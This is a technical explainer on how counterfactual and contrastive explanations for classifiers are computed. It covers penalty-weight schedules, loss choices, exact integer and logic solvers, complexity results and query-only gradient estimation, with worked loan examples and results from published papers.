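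For the third test, Dhurandhar and colleagues trained a single-layer neural network to distinguish 147 autistic people from 146 others using correlations in activity between 200 brain regions. They explained ten of its classifications. In four of the five people classified as autistic, the pertinent positives lay mostly in the visual network, and in all five the pertinent negatives favoured the default mode network. The pattern was reversed in the other five people. They note that this agrees with earlier findings on autism. But the neural network was right only about 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so its explanations are weak evidence about autistic brains.

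On all three datasets, every pertinent negative changed the class and every pertinent positive preserved it. A method that discards any point failing this test scores 100% whenever it returns anything, so the result shows that the searches succeeded but is little evidence of the quality of the explanations.

### Schedules for λ

Since nobody knows the right λ in advance, most programs try several. In Wachter and colleagues' search, which only ever raises λ, the size of each increase determines how far the answer overshoots. Suppose the class in the one-feature model changes at 0.51, and the distance is squared. A λ of 1 gives 0.50, just short of the boundary. Raising λ to 2 gives 0.67, while raising it straight to 10 gives 0.91, nearly twice the change required.

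Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore also lower λ. They run nine searches of 1,000 steps each, starting at λ = 0.1. After a failure they multiply λ by ten, and after a success they average it with an earlier value. Seldon's code records the largest λ that failed and the smallest that succeeded, and after a success it tries their midpoint. With the boundary at 0.51, the first two searches fail and the third succeeds at λ = 10. Six more searches lower λ to 1.14 and move the answer from 0.91 to 0.53. With the boundary at 0.9, the same six searches only improve the answer from 0.909 to 0.900. Finding a single pertinent negative thus takes up to 9,000 gradient steps, which becomes slow when the gradients have to come from queries.

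Seldon's version of Wachter and colleagues' method puts the weight on the distance instead. It lowers that weight from 10⁻¹ to as little as 10⁻¹⁰, equivalent to raising λ from 10 to 10¹⁰. Once it has bracketed the range where counterfactuals exist, it bisects to find the largest distance weight that still produces one.

Raising the weight on the prediction loss and lowering the weight on distance can describe the same trade-offs, but they behave differently in a gradient search. In the one-feature model with squared distance, plain gradient descent settles only if the step size is below 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 9 and a step size of 0.1, a search starting at 0 alternates between 0 and 1.8 forever. A step size of 0.01 works there but fails in the same way at λ = 99. A schedule that multiplies the prediction loss by ten can therefore turn a search that stopped short of the target prediction into one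 that never settles. Lowering the distance weight avoids this because it doesn't scale up the gradient of the prediction loss.

Wachter and colleagues reported that any optimiser able to train the classifier seemed to work equally well. They used Adam, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients and so hides much of this problem. Seldon's code for the contrastive method uses plain gradient descent and caps the gradients, by default between -100 and 100.

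### When the model is too confident

A schedule can also end at a poor answer because the prediction loss is nearly flat at the original input. Replace the one-feature model with a probability that rises steeply around 0.9:

p(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−10(x − 0.9)))

At x = 0, the probability of the target class is about 0.0001. With a squared prediction loss and absolute distance, the objective's minimum stays at x = 0 until λ reaches about 1.08, then jumps to about x = 1.01. No value of λ puts the minimum at x = 0.9, the nearest counterfactual.

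A gradient search that starts at 0 does worse. The prediction loss is so flat there that the search doesn't move until λ reaches about 405. If the steps are small enough, it then moves to about 1.35, which is 50% farther than necessary. Lowering λ and restarting from 0 doesn't help, because the search gets stuck there again. The program can return a closer point only if it saves the valid points the search passes through.

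Using the raw score, 10(x − 0.9), removes the flat region. A hinge loss on that score moves the search as soon as λ exceeds 0.1 and stops it at x = 0.9. Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023) note in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* that programs typically compute the prediction loss from raw scores, known as logits. Their own software does the same because this is often numerically more stable. Dhurandhar and colleagues used logits for the digits and the brain scans. Seldon's versions of both methods use probabilities.

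The gradient also depends on the formula for the prediction loss. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks*, Veglianti, Antonelli and Tolomei (2026) explain networks for data in which one link can join many items. They minimise log p, where p is the probability of the original class. With two classes, the slope of this loss with respect to the raw score is 1 − p, which is only 0.0001 when p = 0.9999. The usual cross-entropy loss for the target class, −log(1 − p), has a slope of p, so it is steepest when the model is most confident in the original class. Veglianti and colleagues also switch off the prediction loss once the class changes, so that only the distance term then moves the candidate back towards the original input.

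### Recognising a bad setting

The other settings leave traces in the output as well. Those in the table follow from the objective and the update rule.

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Margin κ | The answer sits on the boundary, where a rounding error can reverse the class | The answer goes well past the boundary, or the search never succeeds |
| Sparsity weight β | Faint changes appear across many features | Nothing moves until λ is very large |
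| Autoencoder weight γ | Scattered changes flip the class without resembling anything real | The search favours inputs that are easy to rebuild over ones that change the class |
| Step size | The loss is still falling when the run ends | The loss jumps up and down, and features hit the limits of their range |
| Tolerance around the target output | The search rejects valid answers and goes further than it needs to | The search accepts inputs that are still in the original class |

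The meaning of κ depends on whether the scores are logits or probabilities. A margin of 5 is possible between two logits but not between two probabilities, which can differ by at most 1. Anyone who copies that margin from a program that uses logits to one that uses probabilities will get no answers. Seldon's *CEM*, the library's guide to the contrastive method, sets κ to 0 in its examples.

The tolerance is part of Seldon's version of Wachter and colleagues' method, which by default aims for a target-class probability of 1 and accepts anything within 0.05. With two classes, an input that the model places in the target class with a probability of 0.8 would be a valid counterfactual, but the search rejects it and continues. Seldon suggests lowering the target probability for a looser definition of a counterfactual.

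A stopping rule can end a search that is stuck rather than finished. DiCE, the software for Mothilal and colleagues' method, has a typical rule. InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.dice_tensorflow1* shows that, by default, the search runs for between 500 and 5,000 steps and detects convergence using a threshold of 0.00001 on the change in the loss. The loss also barely changes on a flat region, so the run can end close to where it began. Seldon's program checks the class instead, and changes the weight and continues after 50 steps without a counterfactual or 50 in a row with one. Seldon also advises users to log each term of the loss to check that none dominates and that the run is long enough.

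The contrastive method also needs a value at which each feature counts as absent. Black is a natural choice for an image of a digit, but an income has no obvious equivalent. Seldon's library can use each feature's mean or median, and a pertinent negative may then only move features away from that value. For the invented lender, the average applicant earns 46 and owes 8, while the refused applicant earns 30 and owes 10. Raising income from 30 to 45 brings it closer to the average, so the program undoes the change. It undoes small repayments of debt for the same reason. A search in small steps can then only lower income or raise debt, and both lower the score. It therefore finds nothing, even though an income of 45 would mean approval. Seldon stresses that choosing these values takes domain knowledge.

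Artelt and Hammer point out that if the model assigns the original class to an input with every feature absent, the sparsest pertinent positive is that empty input, which explains nothing. They suggest giving only the pertinent negative in such cases, or fixing some features at their original values.

### How sensitive the results are, and whether a program can tune itself

Artelt and Hammer warn that the contrastive method's explanations can depend strongly on the chosen penalties. The Alan Turing Institute's summary of the technique, *Contrastive Explanation Method*, also lists high sensitivity to settings among the technique's limitations. Seldon recommends testing the default values on one's own application, but none of the three sources gives a measurement of this sensitivity.

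Recent papers on other methods do vary the weights systematically. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) reports that, across three datasets, a higher weight on distance made the changes smaller but usually lowered validity, the share of cases that changed class. It recommends picking the "knee" of the curve, where most of the validity remains and the distance has not yet risen steeply.

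*A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (Kinjo, 2026) treats counterfactuals as random draws that become more likely as the weighted objective falls. On simulated data, raising the weight on the prediction loss from 0 to 2 increased the share of draws that met the target from about 9% to 68%. The error of the draw chosen as most probable fell from 8.24 to 0.045 by a weight of 1, then stayed near zero. These figures are averages over only five original inputs.

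The weights do not always determine whether the class changes. *ConceptCF* (2026), a method for time series, varied each of its four weights from 0 to 1. Every returned counterfactual stayed valid, even with no weight on the model's confidence in the target class, so something other than that weight must change the class. Adjusting one weight still affected other qualities of the explanation, such as sparsity and plausibility.

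Despite this sensitivity, many programs use fixed weights. DiCE's defaults are 0.5 for proximity and 1.0 for diversity, whatever the dataset. Altmeyer and colleagues say the weight is typically set by grid search, which means trying a list of values and keeping the best. According to Kinjo, a fixed λ persists because the alternative, minimising distance under a strict condition on the output, is often hard to solve and may have no solution, and because λ can naturally be read as the amount of failure someone will tolerate.

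*GradCFA* (2026) automates part of the tuning but adds settings of its own. Its objective has separate weights for proximity, sparsity, plausibility and diversity, and the program raises the penalty on any of the first three when that term exceeds a threshold. If the final loss is still too high, the program adds random noise to the changed features and searches again. A weight of 0.5 for every term worked on all three test datasets, but the best thresholds differed between datasets. For proximity, the best threshold was 0.2 for credit approval, 0.3 for obesity levels and 0.4 for fetal health. The grid search used the same test data as the reported results, so those results are probably somewhat inflated.

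*ACE* (2025) uses the penalty method, a classical technique that increases λ through a sequence tending to infinity. It penalises the absolute gap between the output and the decision boundary of 0.5, instead of the squared gap. In the one-feature model, the absolute gap lets the output reach its target exactly at a finite λ (1 if the distance is squared), so the sequence can stop early. With the squared gap, the output would reach the target exactly only in the limit of infinite λ.

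A more direct approach is to adjust the weight during a single run according to how far the current answer is from the boundary. In the one-feature model with squared distance, suppose the prediction loss is λ(0.9 − x), λ starts at 0, and the program adds the remaining gap to λ after each solution. The answers are 0, 0.45, 0.675, 0.788 and so on, halving the gap each time, while λ approaches 1.8. This removes the need for a list of weights to try, but the target must be set slightly past the boundary because the answers approach 0.9 from below without reaching it.

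*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, reports good results for this kind of update in training neural networks. In one comparison, the adjusted weights reached 84% accuracy at the required constraint level, while the nearest fixed penalty that met the constraint reached 74%. The updates added about 5% to the computation in one setting and under 2% in another. But on a small non-convex example, simple updates like the one above did not converge, and the method needed a damped rule, which adds a damping coefficient to choose.

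Adjusting the weight can also make the results worse. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) compared a fixed λ with one that rose when few candidates met the constraints and fell otherwise. The fixed value did as well or better on two benchmark problems with 200 and 60 dimensions. The paper attributes this to noisy early estimates of how many candidates meet the constraints, which make the adaptive weight fluctuate. This is less of a problem for a counterfactual search, because a single query is enough to tell whether a candidate belongs to the target class.

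## Imposing hard constraints with exact solvers

A soft constraint expresses a requirement as a penalty, so the search may partly violate it however well the program tunes λ. Some requirements need a hard constraint, which holds for every answer the program returns. The prediction must change, because an application that the lender would still refuse is not a counterfactual. Some features must stay fixed or move only one way; age, for example, cannot decrease. Every value must also be legal, meaning that a real record could contain it.

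Suppose a second lender computes 2I + 3C and approves at 19, where I is income in tens of thousands of pounds and C is the number of debts the applicant has cleared. The applicant earns £30,000 and has cleared 2 debts, so I is 3 and the score is 12. This applicant can't change their income, a cleared debt stays cleared, and C has to be a whole number. A program can handle each requirement in three ways:

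| Requirement | As a penalty | During the search | As a condition for a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender approves | λ × the shortfall below 19 | Test each point and keep only those that pass | 2I + 3C ≥ 19 |
| Income stays fixed | weight × (I − 3)² | Set every change in income to zero | I = 3 |
| Cleared debts never fall | weight × max(0, 2 − C) | Move any C below 2 back to 2 | C ≥ 2 |
| Debts are whole | weight × the gap to the nearest whole number | Round C | C is an integer |

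A squared penalty on income shrinks the change in income but never makes it exactly zero. With squared distance and no extra weight on income, the nearest approved point has an income about £10,800 above the original. When squared changes in income count 100 times as much, the nearest approved point's income is still about £155 above the original.

Masking, which sets the change in a feature to zero after every step, holds income at exactly £30,000. Clamping race in the law-school example had the same effect. A projection replaces a forbidden value with the nearest permitted one, such as by moving C back to 2 whenever it falls lower. Masks and projections work well for fixed and one-way features because the program can correct each feature independently.

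### Why rounding fails

Rounding is also a projection, but it interferes with the search. If the program rounds after every step, it undoes any step that moves C by less than half a debt, so C stays at 2 if the steps are small. Most programs therefore ignore the whole-number condition at first, which is called relaxing the problem, and round at the end. The applicant is 7 points short and each debt adds 3, so the relaxed answer is 2.33 more debts. Rounding gives 2 more, which brings the score to 18, and the applicant is refused again.

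An integer solver returns 3 more debts, for a score of 21. It can find this answer by branch and bound, which also starts from the relaxed answer of 2.33. No whole number lies between 2 and 3, so the solver splits the problem into a branch with at most 2 more debts and a branch with at least 3. The score in the first branch is at most 18, so that branch contains no counterfactual. In the second, the relaxed answer is exactly 3, a whole number, so the solver has found a counterfactual and proved that no nearer one exists.

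Rounding up would have given the same answer here, but it doesn't always. Suppose each further year at the same address adds 1 point and counts as a distance of 0.4, while each debt cleared counts as 1. The relaxed answer is still 2.33 debts, and rounding up gives 3 debts at a distance of 3. Clearing 2 debts and waiting one year also reaches 19, at a distance of 2.4.

A solver can also prove that no counterfactual satisfies the constraints. If the lender considers only income and debts, and the applicant has just two debts to clear, both branches are empty, so no permitted change leads to approval. When a gradient search finds nothing, the applicant can't tell whether no such change exists or the search got stuck.

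### Linear models

Artelt and Hammer note that the linear programme for finding the nearest counterfactual for a linear classifier becomes an integer programme when some features are discrete. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) built an integer programme for credit decisions in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. For each feature a person can change, the user lists the permitted options, including "no change", and the solver must pick exactly one. Fixed features get no options, and features that can change in only one direction get only changes in that direction.

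The user also sets a cost for each listed change in advance, so costs can follow any curve. One formula from Ustun and colleagues bases the cost on a person's percentile rank. Under this formula, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income costs more than six times as much as moving from the 50th to the 55th.

In tests on three credit datasets, the commercial solver CPLEX took less than 0.1 seconds to find the smallest change or prove that none existed. The proof covers only the listed changes, so limits that are too tight can make a model's decisions look harder to change than they are. Ustun and colleagues therefore recommend loose limits.

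These proofs make it possible to audit a model for everyone it refuses. Using records of 30,000 credit card holders, Ustun and colleagues trained nine logistic regressions that differed only in how strongly they favoured using few features. The test error hardly varied, but the sparser models left some people with no permitted change that would lead to approval. Ustun and colleagues traced this to a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan. Recording only recent defaults would give these people a way to gain approval. Among those who already had one, the median person had to move at least one feature by 20 percentiles under the least sparse model and by 39 under the sparsest.

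Legal values can be more complicated than whole numbers. Russell worked with credit data from the scoring company FICO, in which "months since most recent delinquency" contains either a number of months or a code. The code −7 can mean that the person has no delinquencies, and −8 that there are no usable records. These codes are labels, so the difference between −7 and −8 is not one month. Russell therefore splits the field into a number and a set of 0/1 switches, one for each code and one for an actual number of months. Exactly one switch must be on, and the number may vary only when its switch is on.

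Russell calls the region defined by these conditions the "mixed polytope". Its corners are all legal values, so minimising a linear objective over it would give a legal answer. But the condition on the prediction cuts through the region and creates new corners with fractional values, just as the threshold of 19 produced 2.33 debts. Russell therefore requires the switches to take whole values as well. The condition on the prediction is an inequality because changing a switch can move the score past the boundary without landing on it.

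Russell also explains why the penalty version is hard to optimise even without discrete features. Getting the prediction close to the target requires a large λ, which gives the objective a deep, narrow valley along the decision boundary. A hard constraint on the prediction removes the need for λ and so avoids this valley.

### Logic solvers for other models

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) extended exact search beyond linear models. Its program, MACE, translates the model, the distance and the constraints into a single logical formula and passes it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. The formula contains "new age = old age" if age must stay fixed, or "new age ≥ old age" if it may only rise.

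MACE finds the nearest counterfactual by repeatedly halving a range of distances. In the debt example, suppose the range runs from 0 to 8 more debts. The solver finds a counterfactual within 4, proves there is none within 2, and then finds one within 3. Each counterfactual found lowers the upper limit, and each proof raises the lower one. MACE scales distances to between 0 and 1, so the limits are within 0.001 of each other after 10 rounds and within 0.00001 after 17.

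The lower limit makes altered features better evidence of what the model uses. A true nearest counterfactual never alters a feature that the model ignores, but a gradient search may not find the nearest one. MACE can alter an ignored feature only if the change adds less to the distance than the remaining gap, which is at most 0.00001. Switching race or sex adds far more than that, so if MACE's answer switches either one, the model depends on it.

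Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on census, credit card and criminal justice data, using 500 people with unfavourable predictions for each combination of model and distance measure. MACE always found a legal counterfactual. On average, its counterfactuals were closer to the original inputs than those of the rival methods, by 70% on the census data, 75% on the credit card data and 21% on the criminal justice data.

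None of those competing methods used gradient search. One picked the nearest record in the dataset with a different prediction. Such a record always exists but can be far away. Another, a method for tree-based models, found no legal answer for anyone in the census data. The software of Ustun and colleagues found legal answers for only 18% of the census cases under absolute distance. That low figure is weak evidence against integer programming, because the released code did not support ordered features or most features with several categories.

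Fixing a feature can make the nearest counterfactual much more distant. For a random forest on the census data, Karimi and colleagues found that the nearest counterfactual under absolute distance changed the person's age in 20.4% of cases. When they held age fixed for these people, the distance roughly doubled on average. In 7.4% of cases the counterfactual made the person younger, and when they ruled out only a lower age for these people, the distance rose by 61%.

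MACE is slow. The table gives the range of its average times per case across the datasets and distances, with limits within 0.00001 of each other.

| Model | Average seconds per case |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7 to 25 |
| Decision tree | 9 to 35 |
| Random forest | 17 to 108 |
| Neural network with two hidden layers of 10 units | 100 to 44,470 |

The longest average run time was more than 12 hours, for a network with only 20 hidden units. The rival methods averaged less than 15 seconds.

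*GeCo* (Schleich and Zhang, 2021) enforces hard constraints but can't prove that its counterfactual is the nearest one. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines candidates and keeps the best. The user can write rules such as "gender stays the same", "age never falls" and "a higher degree adds at least four years to age". The last rule links two features, so correcting each one separately can't enforce it. The user can also restrict groups of features, such as postcode and city, to combinations that occur in the data. The algorithm considers only candidates that obey these constraints and favours those with few changes. It runs fast enough for interactive use and needs only query access to the model, whereas integer and logic solvers need the model's full description.

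### Trees and forests

A decision tree divides the possible inputs into boxes, one per leaf, and gives every input in a box the same output. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it gives a search no direction to move in. But for a single tree, the nearest counterfactual is easy to find exactly. For each leaf of the target class, a program finds the point in its box nearest to the original input, and keeps the nearest of these points. A tree with eight leaves needs at most eight such calculations.

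A forest averages the outputs of many trees, so the class depends on which leaf the input reaches in each tree. Ten trees with eight leaves each have about a billion combinations of leaves, although many are impossible because their leaves require contradictory feature values. An integer programme gives each leaf a 0/1 variable and requires exactly one active leaf per tree. Further constraints ensure that a single set of feature values can reach all the active leaves, so one leaf can't require income above 40 while another requires it below 35. A last constraint requires the average of the active leaves' outputs to cross the threshold. MACE expresses the same structure in logic, with one clause per leaf that lists the tests on the path to it.

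### Neural networks

*Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* applies integer programming to networks built from ReLU units. Such a unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020) give each unit a 0/1 variable s for whether it is on. If the unit's input z always lies between −4 and 6, its output a must satisfy

- a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z
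- a ≤ 6s
- a ≤ z + 4(1 − s)

When a unit's switch s is 1, the conditions force its output a to equal its weighted input z, and when s is 0, they force a to be 0. The whole network can then be written as linear conditions plus one switch per unit. Twenty units have about a million on-off patterns, and each additional unit doubles that number.

The solver can skip many of these patterns if it has tight limits on z. If z always lies between 1 and 6, for example, the unit is always on and needs no switch. The limits get tighter as the permitted distance from the original input shrinks. One version of the method therefore searches within a very small distance first and doubles it until a counterfactual appears.

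Mohammadi and colleagues also compared their integer programme with DiCE, a gradient search, on 500 cases from each of three datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 10 units. The integer programme found nearer counterfactuals and took less time. It found one for every case, while DiCE failed on only 2, both in the census data. The main gain was in distance, and that may be partly due to tuning, because DiCE ran with its default settings apart from a diversity weight of zero.

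On larger networks the gradient search became faster, but its counterfactuals were still much farther from the original input. The exact method also began to lose its guarantee, because with many linked variables, rounding errors in the solver made it miss some counterfactuals or return more distant ones. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest running two versions of the integer programme and comparing the results.

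### Why exactness is costly

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied a simple form of counterfactual search. All features are 0 or 1, and the task is to decide whether flipping at most k of them can change the predicted class. They proved that the difficulty of this task depends on the type of model.

To check whether flipping k features can change a linear model's classification, a program calculates how far each flip moves the score towards the other class, then flips the k features that move it furthest. If that doesn't change the class, no other k flips will. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches may rejoin, and no path through it tests the same feature twice. For these diagrams, the program starts at the leaves and records at each node the fewest flips needed to reach a leaf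 of the other class. Both methods run in polynomial time, which means their running time grows at most like a fixed power of the model's size.

For multilayer ReLU networks, deciding whether a given number of input flips is enough to change the output is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed set of flips quickly, but no polynomial-time method can solve every case unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. The proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-complete, finding the smallest set of points that touches every link in a graph, and encodes it as a network. A fast way to find the fewest flips would therefore solve the graph problem quickly too. The result holds even for networks with only a few layers.

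The easy result for linear models depends on every flip adding the same distance. If the distances differ, taking the most effective flips first can miss the best combination, just as rounding up to three debts missed the closer option of two debts and a year's wait. The task is then a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Ustun and colleagues' run times show that such cases can still be solved quickly in practice.

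Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collected the known complexity results in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. Finding a counterfactual for a tree ensemble is NP-hard, a result they credit to Cui and colleagues (2015). If the counterfactual must also be plausible, and a neural network is used to measure plausibility, the problem can be NP-complete even for linear models and decision diagrams.

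They also proved that approximation is hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a value of Wachter and colleagues' objective within even an exponentially large factor of the best one for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles or nearest-neighbour models. Tuning λ or the step size can't get around this. A polynomial-time gradient search may do well on most inputs, but it can't guarantee this for all of them.

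These are worst-case results, and the proofs about approximation cover only binary inputs. Artelt and colleagues note that heuristics that stop at local minima often give useful explanations. They recommend studying average cases and accepting a reasonable counterfactual where the application doesn't need the best one.

### How large a network solvers can handle

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma and Urban, 2026) addresses the related problem of finding features that, if held fixed, guarantee the same class however the others vary within a set radius. To show that a feature belongs in the explanation, a verifier has to find a counterfactual, a change within that radius that flips the class. Finding the optimal set of features remains difficult beyond networks with tens of ReLU units.

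They handle larger networks by accepting that the verifier will sometimes run out of time. Their program sorts features into those the verifier proves irrelevant, those for which it finds a counterfactual, and those it can't classify either way. It finds counterfactuals for networks with hundreds of thousands of units, including an image classifier with about 230,000. These large networks were trained in a way that makes such proofs easier, so the program may not handle ordinary networks of the same size.

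De Palma and Urban find counterfactuals within the chosen radius, but these need not be the nearest. If the verifier finds one within a radius of 0.25 and proves that none exists within 0.1, the nearest is between 0.1 and 0.25 from the input. MACE would keep halving that range, but on a large network the verifier may run out of time on the next check.

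## Counting the cost when the model can only be queried

An auditor who can only send queries can't use an integer or logic solver. They can still run a gradient search, estimating the gradient by changing each feature slightly and comparing the outputs. But the number of queries each estimate takes grows with the number of features.

### Two queries per feature

To estimate the slope for one feature, a program raises the feature by a small amount ε, lowers it by the same amount, and computes

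(output after raising − output after lowering) / 2ε

The lender scores income − 0.5 × debt, and the applicant earns 30 and owes 10. With ε = 1, four queries give the whole gradient. Incomes of 31 and 29 give scores of 26 and 24, so the slope for income is 1. Debts of 11 and 9 give scores of 24.5 and 25.5, so the slope for debt is −0.5.

An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, so Van Looveren and Klaise count 1,568 queries for a single step of the search, two per feature. Someone with direct access to the network can get all 784 slopes from one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary predictions.

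The estimate also needs a numerical score. If the lender's interface returns only "approve" or "refuse", all four queries above return "refuse" and every estimated slope is zero. Rounding has a similar effect, since a probability given to two decimal places usually stays the same when a feature moves by a thousandth. A larger ε makes the change big enough to show after rounding, but on a curved model it averages the slope over a wider stretch.

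### Searching towards a prototype

Van Looveren and Klaise tried to reduce both the number of steps and the number of queries in each step. They start from the objective of the contrastive explanation method, with its hinge loss on the prediction, its elastic net and its optional autoencoder term, and add a prototype loss:

θ × (distance from the encoding of x′ to the prototype)²

The encoding is a short list of numbers produced by the compressing half of an autoencoder, and the prototype is a typical encoding for another class. The program builds it in four steps:

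1. It asks the model to classify a sample of data.
2. It encodes every input in the sample.
3. For each class, it averages the K encodings nearest to that of x0.
4. It chooses the nearest of these averages that belongs to a class other than the original.

With K = 5, the prototype of "6" for a handwritten "5" is the average of the five sixes that most resemble that "5". The prototype loss gives the search a direction from the first step, even where the model is so confident that the prediction loss is nearly flat. Without an encoder, the program finds the k-th nearest real case in each class and uses the closest of these as the prototype.

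In the main experiment, Van Looveren and Klaise explained a digit classifier with 98.6% test accuracy. They took 50 test images of each digit and ran each search with three random seeds, which gave 1,500 counterfactuals for each of six losses. All six losses include the elastic net.

| Loss | Other terms | Seconds | Steps | IM1 | Queries if gradients are unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | prediction | 13.06 | 5,158 | 1.56 | 8.1 million |
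| B | prediction, autoencoder | 8.40 | 2,380 | 1.36 | 3.7 million |
| C | prediction, prototype | 3.06 | 835 | 1.16 | 1.3 million |
| D | prediction, autoencoder, prototype | 2.31 | 497 | 1.21 | 780,000 |
| E | prototype | 1.93 | 777 | 1.10 | 777 |
| F | autoencoder, prototype | 4.01 | 1,116 | 1.19 | 1,116 |

The times, steps and IM1 scores (which measure plausibility, with lower being better) are averages from runs that had access to gradients. The last column is the average number of steps multiplied by 1,568 for losses A to D and by 1 for E and F, a calculation that does not come from Van Looveren and Klaise.

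Under loss A, most of the search time went to finding a workable range for λ. (The paper's appendix lists λ as constant at 1, presumably its starting value.) Adding the prototype loss cut the number of steps by 84%. The autoencoder term alone also reduced the number on average, but the reduction varied widely between searches.

Losses E and F leave out the prediction loss, so the search follows the prototype and queries the model once per step, only to check whether the class has changed. Loss E needs 777 queries on average, about a ten-thousandth of the total for loss A. Loss F took more than twice as many steps as loss D and was slower when gradients were available, but without gradients it would need about 1/700 as many queries as loss D.

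Van Looveren and Klaise also timed the search without access to gradients, using one image of each digit on a laptop. A hundred steps took 54.64 seconds with loss A and 0.53 seconds with loss E. At that rate, the 5,158 steps of an average search with loss A would take about 47 minutes.

Dropping the prediction loss removes λ, but θ takes over part of its role. In a model with one feature, where the original input is 0 and the prototype is at 1, the search minimises θ(x − 1)² + x² and ends at θ/(1 + θ). This is the same formula that λ gave with squared distance, except that the slope of the model no longer affects where the search ends. With θ at 200, the value for loss E, the search would end at 0.995, close to the prototype and perhaps well past the decision boundary. The program therefore returns the best valid point of the whole run, not the last one, as the contrastive method does. On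 breast-cancer data, Van Looveren and Klaise found that values of θ from 10 to 200 worked well, but they varied θ only with the prediction loss in place. Without that loss, the search can stop short of the boundary if θ is too small, because no other term pushes it further.

The 777 queries also exclude those needed to build the prototypes. Labelling a sample of 10,000 images takes 10,000 queries, although the labels can be reused for every later explanation. A bank has a comparable sample of applications and an auditor may be able to get one, but a refused applicant who has only their own application can't build a prototype.

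### Breast-cancer data

The second experiment used 569 cases, each with 30 features describing cell nuclei. Van Looveren and Klaise trained a network on 550 of them and explained the other 19, using five seeds for each and real cases as prototypes.

| Terms besides the elastic net | Seconds | Steps | IM1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| prediction | 2.68 | 2,752 | 2.07 |
| prediction, prototype | 0.35 | 253 | 0.94 |
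| prototype | 0.22 | 182 | 0.88 |

With 30 features, a numerical gradient takes 60 queries. By the same arithmetic, the basic loss would need about 165,000 queries per counterfactual, compared with 182 for the prototype loss alone.

The basic loss gave the sparsest counterfactuals on both datasets, as expected, because distance is the only term it balances against the prediction. The prototype loss changed more features, but the extra changes are partly justified because they more often altered several values of the same attribute together. The cancer data record three values for each of ten attributes, such as the mean, error and worst value of the radius, and a nucleus with a larger worst radius would normally have a larger mean radius too. The basic loss made fewer changes but spread them over relatively more attributes.

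### How far to trust IM1

Van Looveren and Klaise introduced IM1 to measure whether a counterfactual resembles its new class. They train one autoencoder on the target class alone and another on the original class alone, use each to reconstruct the counterfactual, and divide the first reconstruction error by the second. A value below 1 means the counterfactual looks more like the target class. On the cancer data, the prototype loss brought the average IM1 below 1. On the digits, the average was 1.10 even with the best loss, so by this measure a typical counterfactual still resembled its original class slightly more.

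*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) reports several problems with IM1. A tiny change that fools the classifier can score well, presumably because it adds almost nothing to either error. Some classes are also easier to rebuild than others, which shifts the ratio regardless of the counterfactual's quality. When three methods were applied to photographs of faces, their average IM1 scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 1.03, and the method whose faces looked most realistic scored worst.

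Their results for digits also cast doubt on whether the prototype method reliably produces recognisable digits. They trained a second classifier and checked how often it also assigned the counterfactuals to the new class. It did so for about 38% of those from the prototype method, 48% or 73% of those from Wachter and colleagues' method, depending on how they scaled the pixels, and more than 90% of those from a generative model. They ran the first two methods with the default settings of Seldon's library, and the generative model explained a different classifier, so the percentages are not a fair ranking of the three methods.

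*Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2019) reports better IM1 scores from a generator trained with neither an autoencoder term nor a prototype term in its loss. IM1 is still used, for instance in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026). The savings in steps and queries don't depend on IM1, so the evidence that prototypes speed up the search is stronger than the evidence that they make its results more plausible.

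### Estimating the slope from random directions

Instead of testing every feature separately, a program can move all of them at once in a random direction and see how the output changes. Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, used this to extend the contrastive explanation method to models they could only query. For d features, a direction u of length 1 and a small distance μ, each estimate is

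d × (f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ × u

and the program averages it over q directions. (The formula printed in the paper divides by μ twice, which looks like a slip.)

For the lender, moving in the direction (0.6, 0.8) raises income by 0.6 and debt by 0.8, so the score rises by 0.2 and the estimate is (0.24, 0.32). The direction (0.8, −0.6) raises the score by 1.1 and gives an estimate of (1.76, −1.32). The average of the two estimates is (1, −0.5), which is the true gradient. The average is exact because the two directions are at right angles, which random directions usually aren't.

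Dhurandhar and colleagues used 50 directions per step for 100 steps, or roughly 5,000 queries for each setting of λ, regardless of the number of features. One of their datasets, on the smell of molecules, has 4,869 features, so two queries per feature would have taken 9,738 queries per step. Using fewer queries makes the gradient estimate noisier, however. Their bound on its expected squared error includes a term proportional to (q + d)/q times the squared length of the gradient, where q is the number of directions and d the number of features. With 50 directions, that ratio is 1.4 for 20 features and about 98 for 4,869. To keep the error constant as features are added, the number of directions has to grow in proportion.

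The method also works on decision trees and random forests, whose true gradients are zero almost everywhere. It estimates the gradient of the model's average output over a ball of radius μ, and averaging turns a sudden jump into a slope if the ball is wide enough to reach the jump.

### Growing spheres and Nelder-Mead

Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021), in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, name Nelder-Mead and growing spheres as standard choices for a black box.

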